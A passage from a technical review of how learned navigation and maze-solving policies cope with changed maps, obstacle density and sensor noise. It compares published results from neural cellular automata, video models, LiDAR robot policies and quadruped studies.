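A more recent solver, from Spitznagel and Keuper's *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), did well when the maze generator changed. It uses a grid in which every cell stores a few numbers and repeatedly updates them with the same small learned rule. The network selects which positions each cell reads, and the selection can change with the maze and from step to step, whereas each cell in an ordinary cellular automaton reads a fixed neighbourhood.

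This matters because information has to cross the whole maze. A version that read only the surrounding 3-by-3 cells produced a valid path in 2.5% of 30-by-30 mazes, while the adaptive version did so in 98.6%. Its path was the shortest in 94.2% of mazes. The adaptive version has about 256,000 parameters, roughly a third as many as DT-Net, and was trained on 1,000 mazes.

Spitznagel and Keuper then tested it, without further training, on 1,000 mazes of the same size from a generator based on Prim's algorithm, which grows a maze outwards from one cell. The network produced a valid path in every maze and the shortest path in 99.4% of them.

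These scores are higher than those on the original test mazes, so the shifted mazes were probably easier. Prim's algorithm tends to make many short dead ends, and it normally produces perfect mazes, which have no loops. Some of the original mazes seem to have loops, since Spitznagel and Keuper mention ties between shortest paths. If so, the change of generator removed loops, whereas DT-Net failed when loops were added.

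The test shows that the solver does not depend on the corridor shapes of its original mazes, but the test did not vary open starts or added loops separately. A video demonstration includes 40-by-40 mazes, but the published scores cover only 20-by-20 and 30-by-30. Spitznagel and Keuper examined which cells the network reads when it solves Sudoku puzzles, and the same analysis on mazes could help identify the network's path-finding rule.

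### Decoy routes for video models

Video generators can also attempt mazes without special training. In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) gave such models an image of a grid with an elf, a gift and patches of frozen lake, and asked for a video of the elf walking to the gift without touching the lake. A tracking program then checked the elf's route.

In Newman and colleagues' main tests, long routes caused most of the difficulty. On 8-by-8 grids, the correlation between route length and success was −0.81 for the model Wan2.2-14B, while the share of lake cells had almost no correlation with success. They also built grids to separate possible causes. In decoy mazes, the gift is very close to the elf, but a lake cell blocks the direct way, so the elf has to walk around it. Detour mazes also place the gift nearby, but behind a longer barrier.

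The table shows the share of individual videos that succeeded and the share of mazes solved by a search that partly generates many videos, then completes the most promising ones.

| Maze | Moves needed | Successful videos | Mazes solved by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1–2 | 60% | 100% |
| Narrow corridor through lake | 3–7 | 69% | 100% |
| Decoy | 4–5 | 6% | 25% |
| Detour, 4-by-4 grid | 8 | 29% | 100% |
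| Detour, 6-by-6 grid | 12 | 0% | 0% |

Route length cannot explain the decoy result, because the corridor mazes need about as many moves and the shorter detours need more. In decoy mazes, the model most often failed by walking straight into the lake. In the shorter detours, it usually moved the gift towards the elf instead. Newman and colleagues attribute the decoy failures to perception, arguing that the nearby gift overwhelms the model. But the model often avoids the lake in corridor mazes, so it can evidently recognise lake cells. Its mistake looks more like the result of a rule to head straight for the goal.

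A video model's later computation seldom corrects its route. The model starts from random noise and gradually removes it, in this case over 40 steps. On 4-by-4 grids, the pattern of movement after five steps was already 93% similar to the final one. Extra iterations let DT-Net extend a path through a larger maze, but most of a video model's later steps only sharpen the picture. Starting again from different noise is more likely to produce a new route than continuing with those steps.

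The search solved one of only four decoy mazes. The elf starts in the top-left corner of the standard grids, so those tests do not cover unfamiliar starts. No test added loops while holding the rest of the grid fixed. A paired test of the decoy effect could keep the valid route at five moves and change only the straight-line distance between the elf and the gift.

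## A LiDAR robot tested across four kinds of map

Jestel and colleagues trained policies for a small wheeled robot on four kinds of computer-generated map and tested every policy on all four. Unlike the maze-solving networks, whose input showed every wall at once, the robot detects only the surfaces around it and has to avoid hitting them while it looks for a route.

### What the policy senses

A LiDAR measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. The distance to a surface is half the pulse's round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light, so a pulse reflected by a wall 5 metres away returns after about 33 nanoseconds. The policy's 1,200 rays cover 270 degrees, so neighbouring rays are about 2 centimetres apart at 5 metres. The rays don't cover the 90 degrees behind the robot, so the policy can drive it forwards at up to 3 metres per second but backwards at only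 0.5.

Each ray stops at the first surface it meets, so the scan doesn't show what is behind a wall. The network processes the three latest observations together, which span two tenths of a second. That is long enough to show how the robot is moving but too short for the policy to remember a junction, so the policy is reactive.

During training, the policy gains reward for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal and loses reward for increasing it. It also gets a bonus inside the goal area and small penalties for coming close to a surface or changing its commands abruptly. A collision brings a final penalty, but running out of time does not. A policy that cannot find its way is therefore better off moving until the time limit than risking a crash.

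### How the generators build their maps

All the maps are square, between 10 and 20 metres on a side. The simplest have obstacles scattered over an open floor, and a robot can usually get past each one with a small swerve.

The maze generator uses a version of Prim's algorithm, which repeatedly picks a random wall at the edge of the open area and removes it if the cell on the other side is still closed. The algorithm never removes a wall between two cells that are already connected, so loops form only when the generator removes some of the remaining walls at the end.

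The corridor-graph generator scatters random points, deletes some of them and links the rest to their neighbours. It keeps a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that still connects every point, so the robot can get everywhere. A spanning tree has no loops, like a perfect maze, but the generator also keeps some of the other links, which add loops. It then widens every link it kept into a corridor. The corridors meet at irregular angles instead of the right angles found in the mazes.

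The tile generator uses Wave Function Collapse, an algorithm that builds a map from small tiles according to rules about which tiles may be neighbours. At first, every tile is possible at every position. The algorithm fixes the tile at one position, rules out tiles that no longer fit at neighbouring positions, and repeats this until every position has one tile. Jestel and colleagues use four settings, which produce warehouses, caverns, labyrinths and fields of obstacles.

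Rules about neighbouring tiles cannot guarantee a route across the map. *Evolutionary Wave Function Collapse* (2026) gives this as an example of what the algorithm cannot learn, and *A Markovian Framing of WaveFunctionCollapse for Procedurally Generating Aesthetically Complex Environments* (2025) reports that the algorithm struggles to ensure that a game level can be solved. Jestel and colleagues therefore use only the largest connected area of free floor on each map.

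### Success on familiar and unfamiliar maps

Jestel and colleagues trained four specialist policies, each on one kind of map, and a combined policy on equal shares of all four. All five used the same network architecture and training budget of 100 million steps, or about 116 days of simulated driving. The generators produced new maps throughout training. The table shows average success rates over three training runs and 1,000 test maps of each kind.

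| Training maps | Scattered obstacles | Mazes | Corridor graphs | Tile layouts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| Mazes | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% | 66.8% |
| Corridor graphs | 93.6% | 50.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Tile layouts | 98.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.1% |
| All four kinds | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

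The scattered-obstacle specialist almost always succeeded on its own kind of map but almost never in mazes, where it scored 72 points below the maze specialist. The maze specialist scored only 15 points below the scattered-obstacle specialist among scattered obstacles.

However, training on the hardest maps did not prepare a policy for all the others. The maze specialist fell 52 points short of the tile specialist in tile layouts, while the tile specialist fell only 16 points short of the maze specialist in mazes. The tile specialist transferred best, averaging 84% on the three kinds of map it had not trained on. Its four settings may have helped by exposing it to both open floor and corridors.

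The combined policy had the highest average. Only about a quarter of its practice episodes were in mazes, but it did about as well there as the maze specialist. Its 1.6-point lead could easily be due to chance, with only three training runs for each policy. It never scored more than 0.4 points below the specialist for any kind of map, so training on the mixture barely lowered its scores.

The mazes and corridor graphs differ in corridor width as well as connectivity. Widths range from 0.5 to 1.25 metres in the mazes but start at 0.7 metres in the corridor graphs, so about 27% of the mazes had corridors narrower than any the graph specialist had trained in. Jestel and colleagues attribute its crashes in mazes to tight right-angled passages, but the narrower corridors may also explain some of them.

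### Crashing, circling and running out of time

The next table divides the failures by type. Each cell gives the collision rate, then the timeout rate.

| Training maps | Scattered obstacles | Mazes | Corridor graphs | Tile layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 0.5% / 0.0% | 96.7% / 0.0% | 50.3% / 0.1% | 49.3% / 0.2% |
| Mazes | 9.4% / 6.0% | 2.8% / 22.1% | 5.0% / 29.5% | 17.4% / 40.7% |
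| Corridor graphs | 6.4% / 0.0% | 29.0% / 20.1% | 0.7% / 2.5% | 12.6% / 6.9% |
| Tile layouts | 1.3% / 0.0% | 18.9% / 22.3% | 3.9% / 2.6% | 1.7% / 4.9% |
| All four kinds | 0.9% / 0.0% | 4.2% / 19.1% | 1.0% / 2.0% | 2.9% / 3.9% |

The scattered-obstacle specialist almost always failed by crashing. In mazes, it drove straight towards the goal and made no attempt to avoid the walls.

The maze specialist timed out much more often. Jestel and colleagues found that when there were no walls near the goal, it arrived too fast, overshot and circled the goal until time ran out. They attribute this to the speed it had learned in corridors. Since a maze goal always has walls nearby, the policy may have learned the shortcut of slowing down for walls instead of for the goal. A paired test could check this by placing the same goal on open floor and between two short walls.

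Circling does not explain all the maze specialist's failures. Among scattered obstacles, the specialist crashed more often than it timed out. The timeout rate also includes both robots that circle the goal and robots that never get near it, and the published paths that show circling come from only a few example maps.

The combined policy kept its collision rate below 5% on every kind of map, but it often could not find a way around the walls in mazes and timed out in 19.1% of them. A learned shortcut in the strict sense cannot explain these timeouts, because the policy had trained in mazes from the same generator and so faced no distribution shift.

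### Learned shortcut, unfamiliar walls or excessive speed

The scattered-obstacle specialist may have learned to head for the goal and swerve around obstacles, which would work well on open floor but lead into dead ends in a maze. This shortcut could explain why it went the wrong way in mazes, but not why it hit walls that its LiDAR had measured correctly. A robot that followed the rule and still avoided obstacles would get stuck in front of a wall and time out, and the specialist never timed out in mazes.

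Continuous walls may have produced a sensor pattern that was unfamiliar to the policy. Among scattered obstacles, some rays usually pass through a gap and return long distances, and the policy may have learned to steer towards those gaps. In front of a long wall, readings across a wide angle all shorten together and show no gap. The policy was already used to narrow spaces, because the guaranteed gap between scattered obstacles had the same range of widths as the maze corridors.

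The results on corridor graphs do not settle the question. The specialist reached 49.6% of goals on these maps, which also have continuous walls, so such walls did not always make it crash. It may have succeeded on trips where the corridors led fairly directly to the goal, which would fit the shortcut explanation, or the wider corridors may have given it more room for error.

The information a network extracts from a scan can greatly affect how well a robot navigates. In *RangeNav*, Foo, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a LiDAR encoder, the part of the network that condenses each scan, before training the rest of the policy. They compared an encoder that had learned only to reconstruct scans with one that had also learned to label surfaces and predict an overhead map of free space. On maps with pits in the floor, the policy with the first encoder succeeded 26.8% of the time and the policy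 with the second 92.1%. Both policies had trained on such maps, so this perception fault was visible in the training environments. A similar fault in the scattered-obstacle specialist could stay hidden until the specialist met long walls, which it had never needed to recognise.

Speed is another possible cause. Jestel and colleagues also tested a classical controller called Carrot, which steers towards a point half a metre ahead on a path from an A* planner. Carrot always has a correct route and moves forward at a fixed speed.

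| Carrot's speed | Scattered obstacles | Mazes | Corridor graphs | Tile layouts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 99.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 92.5% | 96.8% |
| 1.5 m/s | 97.6% | 34.0% | 68.1% | 46.8% | 61.7% |
| 2.0 m/s | 83.4% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 2.8% | 24.9% |

At 2.0 metres per second, Carrot did worse in mazes than the scattered-obstacle specialist, although it had a route to follow. The radius of a vehicle's tightest turn is its speed divided by its maximum turning rate. If Carrot has the same limit of 2 radians per second as the learned policies, this radius is half a metre at its lowest speed and one metre at 2.0 metres per second. It would then swing wide at right-angled bends, because the corridors are at most 1.25 metres across. The specialist could drive at up to 3 metres per second and had learned its speeds on open floor, so its near-total failure in mazes is weak evidence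 that it could not find a route.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the unchanged specialist a series of nearby waypoints instead of the final goal. Gu and colleagues did this with another learned LiDAR policy, DRL-DCLP, on 100 difficult obstacle courses. A program chose waypoints that led around whatever blocked the direct line. Success rose from 71.3% to 86.0% and timeouts fell from 21.0% to 4.5%, with no retraining. The obstacles and sensors had not changed, so DRL-DCLP could already drive past most of the obstacles that had trapped it.

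DRL-DCLP had mostly failed by timing out, unlike the scattered-obstacle specialist, so the result may not carry over to the specialist. If the specialist followed waypoints through a maze safely, its main fault would be heading straight for the goal. If it still crashed, the experimenter could lower its top speed. If it crashed even at low speed, the unfamiliar walls would be the likely cause. A simpler check would be to put one long wall on an open floor, beside the direct route to the goal but not blocking it. Jestel and colleagues did not run these tests.

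### Adding memory or directions from a planner

In a second experiment, Jestel and colleagues trained four versions of the combined policy to find out what it lacked in mazes. One was reactive, as before. Another had a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a memory that updates itself at each step by

hₜ = (1 − zₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + zₜ·h̃ₜ

Here h is the stored state, h̃ is a proposed new state and z, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of h that h̃ replaces. The network learns when to make z large or small. If z stayed at 0.01, about 37% of an old value would remain after 100 steps, or 10 seconds. The other two versions, one reactive and one with a GRU, also received directions along the next 2.5 metres of an A* path.

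| Policy | Scattered obstacles | Mazes | Corridor graphs | Tile layouts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 99.7% | 70.3% | 97.4% | 93.3% | 90.2% |
| With GRU | 98.7% | 81.0% | 98.1% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Reactive, with directions | 98.9% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 98.9% |
| With GRU and directions | 98.9% | 97.0% | 99.6% | 97.6% | 98.3% |

All four had trained on every kind of map, so unfamiliar maps do not explain these differences. With directions, the reactive policy reached 98.8% of maze goals, which shows that the network could steer through the corridors. Without directions, it failed in about 30% of mazes because it lacked the ability to work out or keep track of a route. The scattered-obstacle specialist's much larger failure has a different cause, since the same kind of network did far better when it had trained in mazes.

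The directions also change the task, because A* searches the simulator's complete map and its path enters a dead end only if the goal is there. The policy no longer has to choose a branch at a junction or recognise places it has already visited. Its 98.8% score therefore measures how well it follows a known route, not whether it could find its way through an unknown maze. Carrot, which uses no learning, reached 96.8% of maze goals on the same information at 1.0 metre per second.

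The main benefit of learning was speed control. The policies with directions slowed down before tight passages. In successful episodes, they reached the goal in under 8 seconds on average, compared with 15.4 seconds for Carrot at its lowest speed. A classical controller that slowed down for bends would have been a stronger baseline.

Gu and colleagues used a program that chose waypoints from the current LiDAR scan, the robot's last eight positions and the previous waypoint, without a complete map. The program still greatly reduced timeouts, so this limited information was often enough to escape from a trap, and the learned policy had not made good use of it.

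Changing the reward did not have the same effect. In the second experiment, all four policies earned reward for progress along the A* path, so training no longer punished necessary detours. But a policy also needs some way to choose the right detour. The reactive policy scored 70.3% in mazes, below the 76.7% scored by the first experiment's combined policy, which had been rewarded for straight-line progress.

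*REASAN* (2025) trains a legged robot to navigate with a recurrent memory and guidance from a path-finding program. The program supplies a field of directions towards the goal during training, because long detours and dead ends are hard to learn from the goal reward alone. The navigation policy itself works from distance readings and the goal's position. Testing such a policy in an unseen maze would measure its own route-finding, unless A* supplied directions during the test.

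### Why recurrence closes only part of the gap

In mazes, the GRU gained 10.7 points over the reactive policy, a little over a third of the gain from directions. Some of the GRU's gain may come from the different batch sizes and fewer parallel simulations that Jestel and colleagues used to train the recurrent policies. They also trained the memory on stretches of 64 steps, or 6.4 seconds, so training could not directly use a mistake at a junction to correct what the network had stored more than 6.4 seconds earlier. A long dead end may take longer than that to explore.

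Ordinary recurrent networks may also be poorly suited to remembering places. Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025) found in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* that these networks store the order of events well but have trouble combining views from different positions. When a robot turns round, a wall that was on its left is now on its right, and its memory has to account for this. Yang and colleagues modified the recurrent unit to make such transformations easier to learn.

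In unseen mazes, a robot with a forward-facing depth camera succeeded 68.1% of the time with a GRU, 70.3% with an LSTM, another standard memory unit, and 76.0% with the modified unit. In one example, the robot went back and forth in a dead-end corridor with the LSTM but found its way out with the modified unit. Yang and colleagues tested only the best training run of each type, so the comparison does not show how much results vary between runs.

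Their other tests show that the length of the memory matters. A policy that received its last four observations succeeded in 38.2% of episodes across all their environments. Replacing those observations with the modified recurrent memory, and changing nothing else, raised success to 66.3%. Another policy had a local map and a record of roughly the last 20 metres of its path. In a corridor about 30 metres long, it went back and forth without finding the way out.

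### Dead ends on physical robots

Jestel and colleagues transferred several policies, without further training, to a physical RoboMaster, a small robot whose wheels let it move sideways. They mapped the laboratory beforehand so the robot could locate itself and the goal, but they did not give these policies the map. In an open arena, the combined policy reached its goal among tables, traffic cones, containers and footballs, none of which had appeared in its training.

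They also built a small maze and describe one run for each of three policies. The scattered-obstacle specialist drove straight at the goal and hit the dividing wall. The combined policy entered a dead end, came out, headed for the goal again, re-entered the same dead end and never reached the goal. The GRU policy entered that dead end once, briefly explored another and drove to the goal. These runs match the simulations, but one run per policy is too few to estimate how often each would succeed.

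Gu and colleagues set up four indoor scenes with narrow gaps and partly enclosed spaces for a wheeled robot. DRL-DCLP got trapped in every scene when it received only the final goal, but it reached the goal each time with waypoints.

A similar failure occurred outdoors at a much larger scale. In *WildOS*, Shah, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent a four-legged robot towards a goal beyond a fence, with a trail on either side. The left trail looked shorter and pointed more directly at the goal, but a parked car blocked it further along. They compared WildOS, which records explored places and unexplored openings in a graph, with LRN, which picks a heading from the current camera images and keeps no record of where it has been. Both used the same network to detect openings in the images.

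Each system made three runs. WildOS took the left trail, met the car, turned back and reached the goal by the right trail every time. LRN also turned back, but its left camera kept detecting the opening to the blocked trail, and the robot kept returning there. An operator stepped in when the robot got no closer to the goal for more than 60 seconds and stayed within a 10-metre radius. This happened once in every LRN run, and the robot reached the goal only after the operator moved it about 5 metres along the right trail.

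If the two systems were equally reliable, three successes and three failures would still divide this way by chance 1 time in 20. The robot's repeated return to the blocked trail is stronger evidence than the count, because a system with no memory of explored places would be expected to do that. WildOS stores the graph and searches it with a standard path-finding algorithm, so, unlike the GRU policy, it does not have to learn to remember dead ends.

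## Changing the number, size and spacing of obstacles

Jestel and colleagues used different kinds of map, and a policy trained among scattered obstacles almost never reached the goal in a maze. A milder test keeps the same kind of map but makes it more crowded, either by raising the obstacle density (the number of obstacles per square metre of floor) or by enlarging each obstacle. The obstacles remain separate, but the clearance between them shrinks. An experimenter can make this change in small steps to find the point at which a policy starts to fail.

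### How density narrows the gaps

Suppose round trees of radius r stand at random, independent positions, with δ trees per square metre. The average distance from the centre of a tree to the centre of its nearest neighbour is 1/(2√δ), so the average gap between the two trunks is

gap = 1/(2√δ) − 2r

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, tested a simulated four-legged robot 60 centimetres wide among trees of the same width. The table applies the formula to their six tree densities. The last two columns also assume random positions and ignore the walls of the room.

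| Trees per m² | Trees in a 30-by-30-metre room | Average gap to nearest tree | Trees whose nearest gap is too narrow for the robot | LiDAR beams that hit a tree within 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 4.40 m | 4% | 6% |
| 0.02 | 18 | 2.94 m | 9% | 11% |
| 0.04 (training) | 36 | 1.90 m | 17% | 21% |
| 0.08 | 72 | 1.17 m | 30% | 38% |
| 0.12 | 108 | 0.84 m | 42% | 51% |
| 0.16 | 144 | 0.65 m | 52% | 62% |

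Between the training density and the highest test density, the average gap between trees shrinks from about three robot widths to just over one. The room still stays open, because the robot's centre has to keep 60 centimetres from the centre of every tree, which rules out only about 17% of the floor at the highest density. Blocked gaps would join into barriers across a large room only at about one tree per square metre. But three times as many sensor beams now hit a tree. A policy may therefore fail because the scans look unfamiliar or because it cannot steer precisely enough through the narrower gaps.

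### A quadruped trained at one density

Zhang and colleagues used a fixed controller for walking and trained only the policy that chooses the robot's velocity. Each policy trained at 0.04 trees per square metre and then attempted 100 episodes at each of the six densities. A composite score gives the denser settings more weight:

S = [S(0.01) + S(0.02) + S(0.04) + 1.5·S(0.08) + 2·S(0.12) + 2.5·S(0.16)] / 9

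S(δ) is the success rate at density δ. The table shows the policies the study started with. The expert is a program that follows A* paths on a complete map.

| How the policy learned | Composite score |
|---|---|
| PPO, with A* paths as extra information during training | 85.8 |
| PPO | 83.0 |
| Imitating the expert's velocities | 78.7 |
| Imitating the expert's path as a series of waypoints | 63.4 |
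| Offline reinforcement learning from the expert's recorded runs | 63.0 |

Zhang and colleagues plot the success rate at each density but give no table of values. They describe losses of tens of points at the highest density and say that the two lowest-scoring policies lose the most at densities of 0.12 and above. The composite score also puts a lower limit on the weighted average success rate at the two highest densities. The PPO policy needed at least 66% there to score 83.0, even if it never failed at the four lowest densities. The same calculation gives a minimum of 26% for the offline policy.

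Changing the shape or size of the trees lowered performance by only 4 to 9 points at worst, so the study concentrated on density. But this comparison depends on how far each property changed. At the training density, the trees' radius would have to roughly triple to narrow the average gap to 0.65 metres, the average at the highest density.

Obstacle size matters more in some other tasks. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained robot arms to reach a target without touching an obstacle. Arms trained with small obstacles did poorly with large ones, while training with large obstacles transferred better to small ones. The arms reached a smaller share of targets when obstacles were larger, even when every target was within reach, but the final collision rate stayed at about 4%.

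Very small obstacles can cause a different problem because a sensor may miss them. *CMRL* (2026), a paper on drones, attributes the failures of two older methods among very thin obstacles to this problem. The two methods' success rates there were within 7 points of each other at every density. But the success rate of one of them, MAVRL, fell 19 points from the sparsest layout to the densest, so crowding must also have contributed.

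### Memorised coordinates

The quadruped policy receives 64 LiDAR distances, the distance and direction to the goal, and its last three velocity commands. An early version also received the robot's x and y coordinates in the room. Zhang and colleagues report that this version memorised coordinates and failed when the room's dimensions changed.

In a room of fixed size, a given coordinate is always the same distance from the wall. If the origin is at the centre of a 30-metre room, a policy could learn to turn back at x = 14 without using its LiDAR. In a 20-metre room, it would hit the wall at x = 10. Moving the trees would not expose this learned shortcut, because the walls would stay in the same place.

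The researchers removed the coordinates and later described the goal only by its distance and direction. Without coordinates, the policy has to detect walls with its LiDAR. The distance input is the distance to the goal in metres divided by 42.4, the diagonal of the training room, so a goal 10 metres away produces the same number in a room of any size.

Agents in other experiments also did better with inputs measured relative to themselves. In a single-room task, Song replaced the goal's position relative to the agent with its absolute position, and a PPO agent's success fell by 40%, as if it had received no goal at all. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) found that agents in a grid world generalised better when the view moved with them. Because such a view can also hide part of the room, the study repeated the comparison with a view large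 enough to show the whole room, and concluded that the moving frame of reference caused the benefit.

Removing inputs can also take away information the policy needs. A version of the quadruped policy without past commands kept switching between left and right when a tree stood directly ahead and both sides looked equally good. If the robot stopped to turn, its LiDAR readings hardly changed, so it faced the same choice again and eventually ran out of time. Adding the last three commands let it keep to its first choice, and a later test showed that one command was enough. An earlier controller had hidden this lack of memory by always pushing the robot forwards.

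The evidence about coordinates is limited because Zhang and colleagues describe the failure in one line and give no success rates for the early design. In preliminary tests, changing the room's size reduced performance by fewer than 10 points, which suggests that the remedy worked. A direct test would be to train two policies that differ only in whether they receive coordinates, then compare them in rooms of both sizes.

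### Experiments run by AI agents

Language-model agents designed and ran most of the experiments in the quadruped study. Before each one, they had to record a prediction and the result that would refute it, and they could not edit either afterwards. The researchers ran this process twice, once with a program that stood in for a researcher's judgement about which experiments were worthwhile and once without it. Results refuted 20 of the agents' 27 predictions in one run and 19 of 27 in the other. In one case, the agents recorded a gain of 2.6 points as a failure because they had predicted at least 3. An audit of the code found no case of the agents breaking the rules on sensors, training density or scoring.

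The best trained policy came after two predictions had been refuted. The agents noticed that the expert turned but never stepped sideways in any of about 8.65 million recorded moments. They added braking and sidestepping to the expert's behaviour and trained the same kind of imitation policy on new recordings, which raised the composite score from 78.7 to 91.0. Much of the original policy's trouble in dense forests therefore came from never having seen the expert sidestep.

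The written predictions make failures harder to hide, but they do not remove selection bias. Although the high densities were new to the policies, the agents saw scores from all six densities after every experiment and could use them to guide the search. Choosing the best of many designs by these scores makes the winner look better than it is, by about 1.9 points in one case, according to the audit. The highest score in the study, 92.4, came from a filter that corrects a trained policy's commands near obstacles. The agents chose the filter's setting from five candidates by their test scores.

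Four of the five starting policies also came from a single training run each. With 100 episodes per density, random variation between episodes alone gives each composite score a 95% margin of error of roughly 3 to 4 points, so the order of the two PPO policies is uncertain. The gain from sidestepping is more certain, because it is still almost 10 points when compared with a retrained version of the original imitating policy, which averaged 81.3 over three runs. A final test at a density the agents had never used, such as 0.10 or 0.20, would give a fairer estimate of the winner's score.

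These safeguards do not cover the findings about coordinates, shape and size. Those come from earlier work, which the researchers summarised in the agents' instructions.

### Three graded shifts in SAFTER

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) trained a four-legged robot in five hand-made maps, each 15 metres square with round obstacles of radius 0.6 metres, and tested it in three new maps.

- Low shift has more obstacles, arranged in rows as in training, and reverses the start and goal areas.
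- Medium shift has about as many obstacles as low shift, but narrower passages between the rows.
- High shift has obstacles of different sizes, including a square one, and still tighter gaps.

The plain policy learned with SAC and sent its commands straight to the robot. SAFTER adds a filter, during both training and testing, that checks whether the robot could still brake safely. The filter predicts a stop over the next four seconds and checks up to 120 LiDAR points at 20 moments. At each moment, every obstacle point has to satisfy

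x²/0.59² + y²/0.39² ≥ 1

where x and y are its distances in metres ahead of and beside the robot's centre. If the predicted stop leaves too little room, the filter changes the command as little as it can. The robot is 31 centimetres wide, but this condition requires a passage of about 79 centimetres, and the filter asks for more room at the end of the stop.

The table shows success rates over 500 episodes in each map. The simpler filter uses only the current clearance, without predicting a stop. SEA-Nav and CBF-RL are other learning methods with built-in safety measures.

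| Method | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% |
| SAC with simpler filter | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% |
| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| SEA-Nav | 93.8% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| CBF-RL | 61.2% | 46.2% | 31.0% |

Neither plain SAC nor SAFTER timed out, so all their failures were collisions, falls or contact with the outer wall. Across the three maps, plain SAC failed in 65.8%, 79.2% and 82.6% of runs, and SAFTER in 1.2%, 11.4% and 38.6%. Both used the same kind of LiDAR, so missing sensor information is unlikely to explain plain SAC's crashes on the low-shift map.

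The plain policy reached 90% success during training, so it lost most of its success at the first step, from training to low shift. That step changes both the number of obstacles and the direction of travel, and with only five training maps the policy may have learned routes it recognised from the scans. Swapping start and goal in a training map, without adding obstacles, would help separate these explanations. The step from low to medium is the easiest to interpret, because the passages narrow while the number of obstacles stays about the same. The step to high shift changes size, shape and clearance together, so the further loss can't be clearly attributed to any one of them.

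SAFTER's success depends on how the policy learns from the filter's corrections, as well as on the filter itself. Cinun and Hu tested a version that kept the filter active but used a training algorithm that did not account for how the filter's correction depends on the original command. Success on the high-shift map fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. On the training maps, the normal SAFTER policy succeeded 95.1% of the time with the filter switched off and 99.7% with it on. They did not publish the same comparison for the shifted maps, which would show how much the policy still relies on the filter there.

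On a physical robot, SAFTER succeeded in 73.3% of 30 trials in one layout and 76.7% of 30 in another, compared with 10% and 0% for plain SAC. Its 10-point lead over the best alternative in the first layout could be due to chance, but its 60-point lead in the second is too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

### When more walls shorten the route

More obstacles do not always make a task harder. In *Neuromorphic Navigation in Static and Dynamic Environments with Dual-Timescale Neuron-Astrocyte Memory*, Tsybina, Antonova and colleagues (2026) built an agent from simulated neurons and astrocytes, a type of brain cell. The agent searches 10-by-10 grids without knowing where the goal is, and astrocyte activity discourages it from returning to squares it visited within about the last 100 steps. The experimenters vary the share of neighbouring squares that have a wall between them, and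 discard layouts in which the agent cannot reach the goal.

The table gives the median number of steps on completed routes. Trémaux's algorithm is a classical method that marks each passage and never uses one more than twice. The random explorer turns back only when it has no other move.

| Agent | No walls | 20% walls | 40% walls | 60% walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron-astrocyte network | 60 | 68 | 101.5 | 37 |
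| Trémaux's algorithm | 86 | 80 | 68 | 29 |
| Random explorer | 97 | 99 | 116 | 53 |

The number of open passages explains the peak at 40%, rather than failed searches, since the network completed at least 96% of routes at every density. At 40% walls, 108 of the 180 possible passages remain, slightly more than the 99 needed to connect every cell, so most cells usually still connect, but with few loops and many dead ends. At 60%, only 72 remain, so the grid breaks into at least 28 separate parts. The start and goal have to lie in the same part, so they are usually close together.

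Trémaux's algorithm needed fewer steps each time density increased, so the peak at 40% also depends on the agent. The network's memory can block a corridor that it has to walk back through, so dead ends hurt its performance. A wall-follower gained the most from extra walls. Its success rate rose from 8.7% on the open grid to 96.5% at 60% walls. The network started each of these trials with new random connections, so no training distribution or learned shortcut can explain how its performance changed with density.

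### A curve over density

The ranking of two methods can depend on which shifted environment they are tested in. In Cinun and Hu's tests, SEA-Nav beat CBF-RL by 33 points on the low-shift map but lost to it by 31 on the high-shift map. The size of the gap can also change. Among very large obstacles in *CMRL*, the new method led MAVRL by 17 points at a spacing of 7 metres and by 41 points at 6 metres.

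A weighted average hides similar differences. Under the quadruped study's formula, a policy that succeeds 70% of the time at every density has a composite score of 70, and so does one that always succeeds at the four lowest densities but only 40% of the time at the two highest. These policies need different remedies because the first is weak at every density, while the second has trouble only in tight spaces.

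Testing at both low and high obstacle density is better than testing at only one. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026) reserves two warehouse layouts for testing, a sparse one with 9 to 12 objects and a dense one with 30 to 38. But testing only the two extremes would have missed the peak in the maze study, where routes were shorter at 60% walls than on the open grid.

A fuller report would plot success at several obstacle densities above and below the training density, and give the typical gap between obstacles in robot widths. It would also include results from a reference planner and from a policy trained at each test density, to separate the drop in success caused by a harder task from the drop caused by training at a different density.

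## Sensor noise and changed appearance

Adding obstacles changes both the routes through an environment and the sensor readings along them, while sensor noise changes only the readings. A reference planner with the true map would therefore find the same path with or without noise. A policy can still fail under noise, either because of its decision rule or because of the part of the system that interprets its sensors. Experimenters can also repaint an environment, which changes how surfaces look but not the distances or the sensor.

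### Four kinds of error in a distance reading

Let d be the true distance and d̃ the sensor's reading. N(m, σ²) is a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The table applies four common noise models to an object 2 metres away.

| Noise model | Formula | Example | Reading at 2 metres | Average of many readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive Gaussian | d̃ = d + ε, ε ~ N(0, σ²) | σ = 0.1 m | 1.80–2.20 m, 95% of the time | 2.00 m |
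| Multiplicative | d̃ = d·ε, ε ~ N(1, σ²) | σ = 0.2 | 1.22–2.78 m, 95% of the time | 2.00 m |
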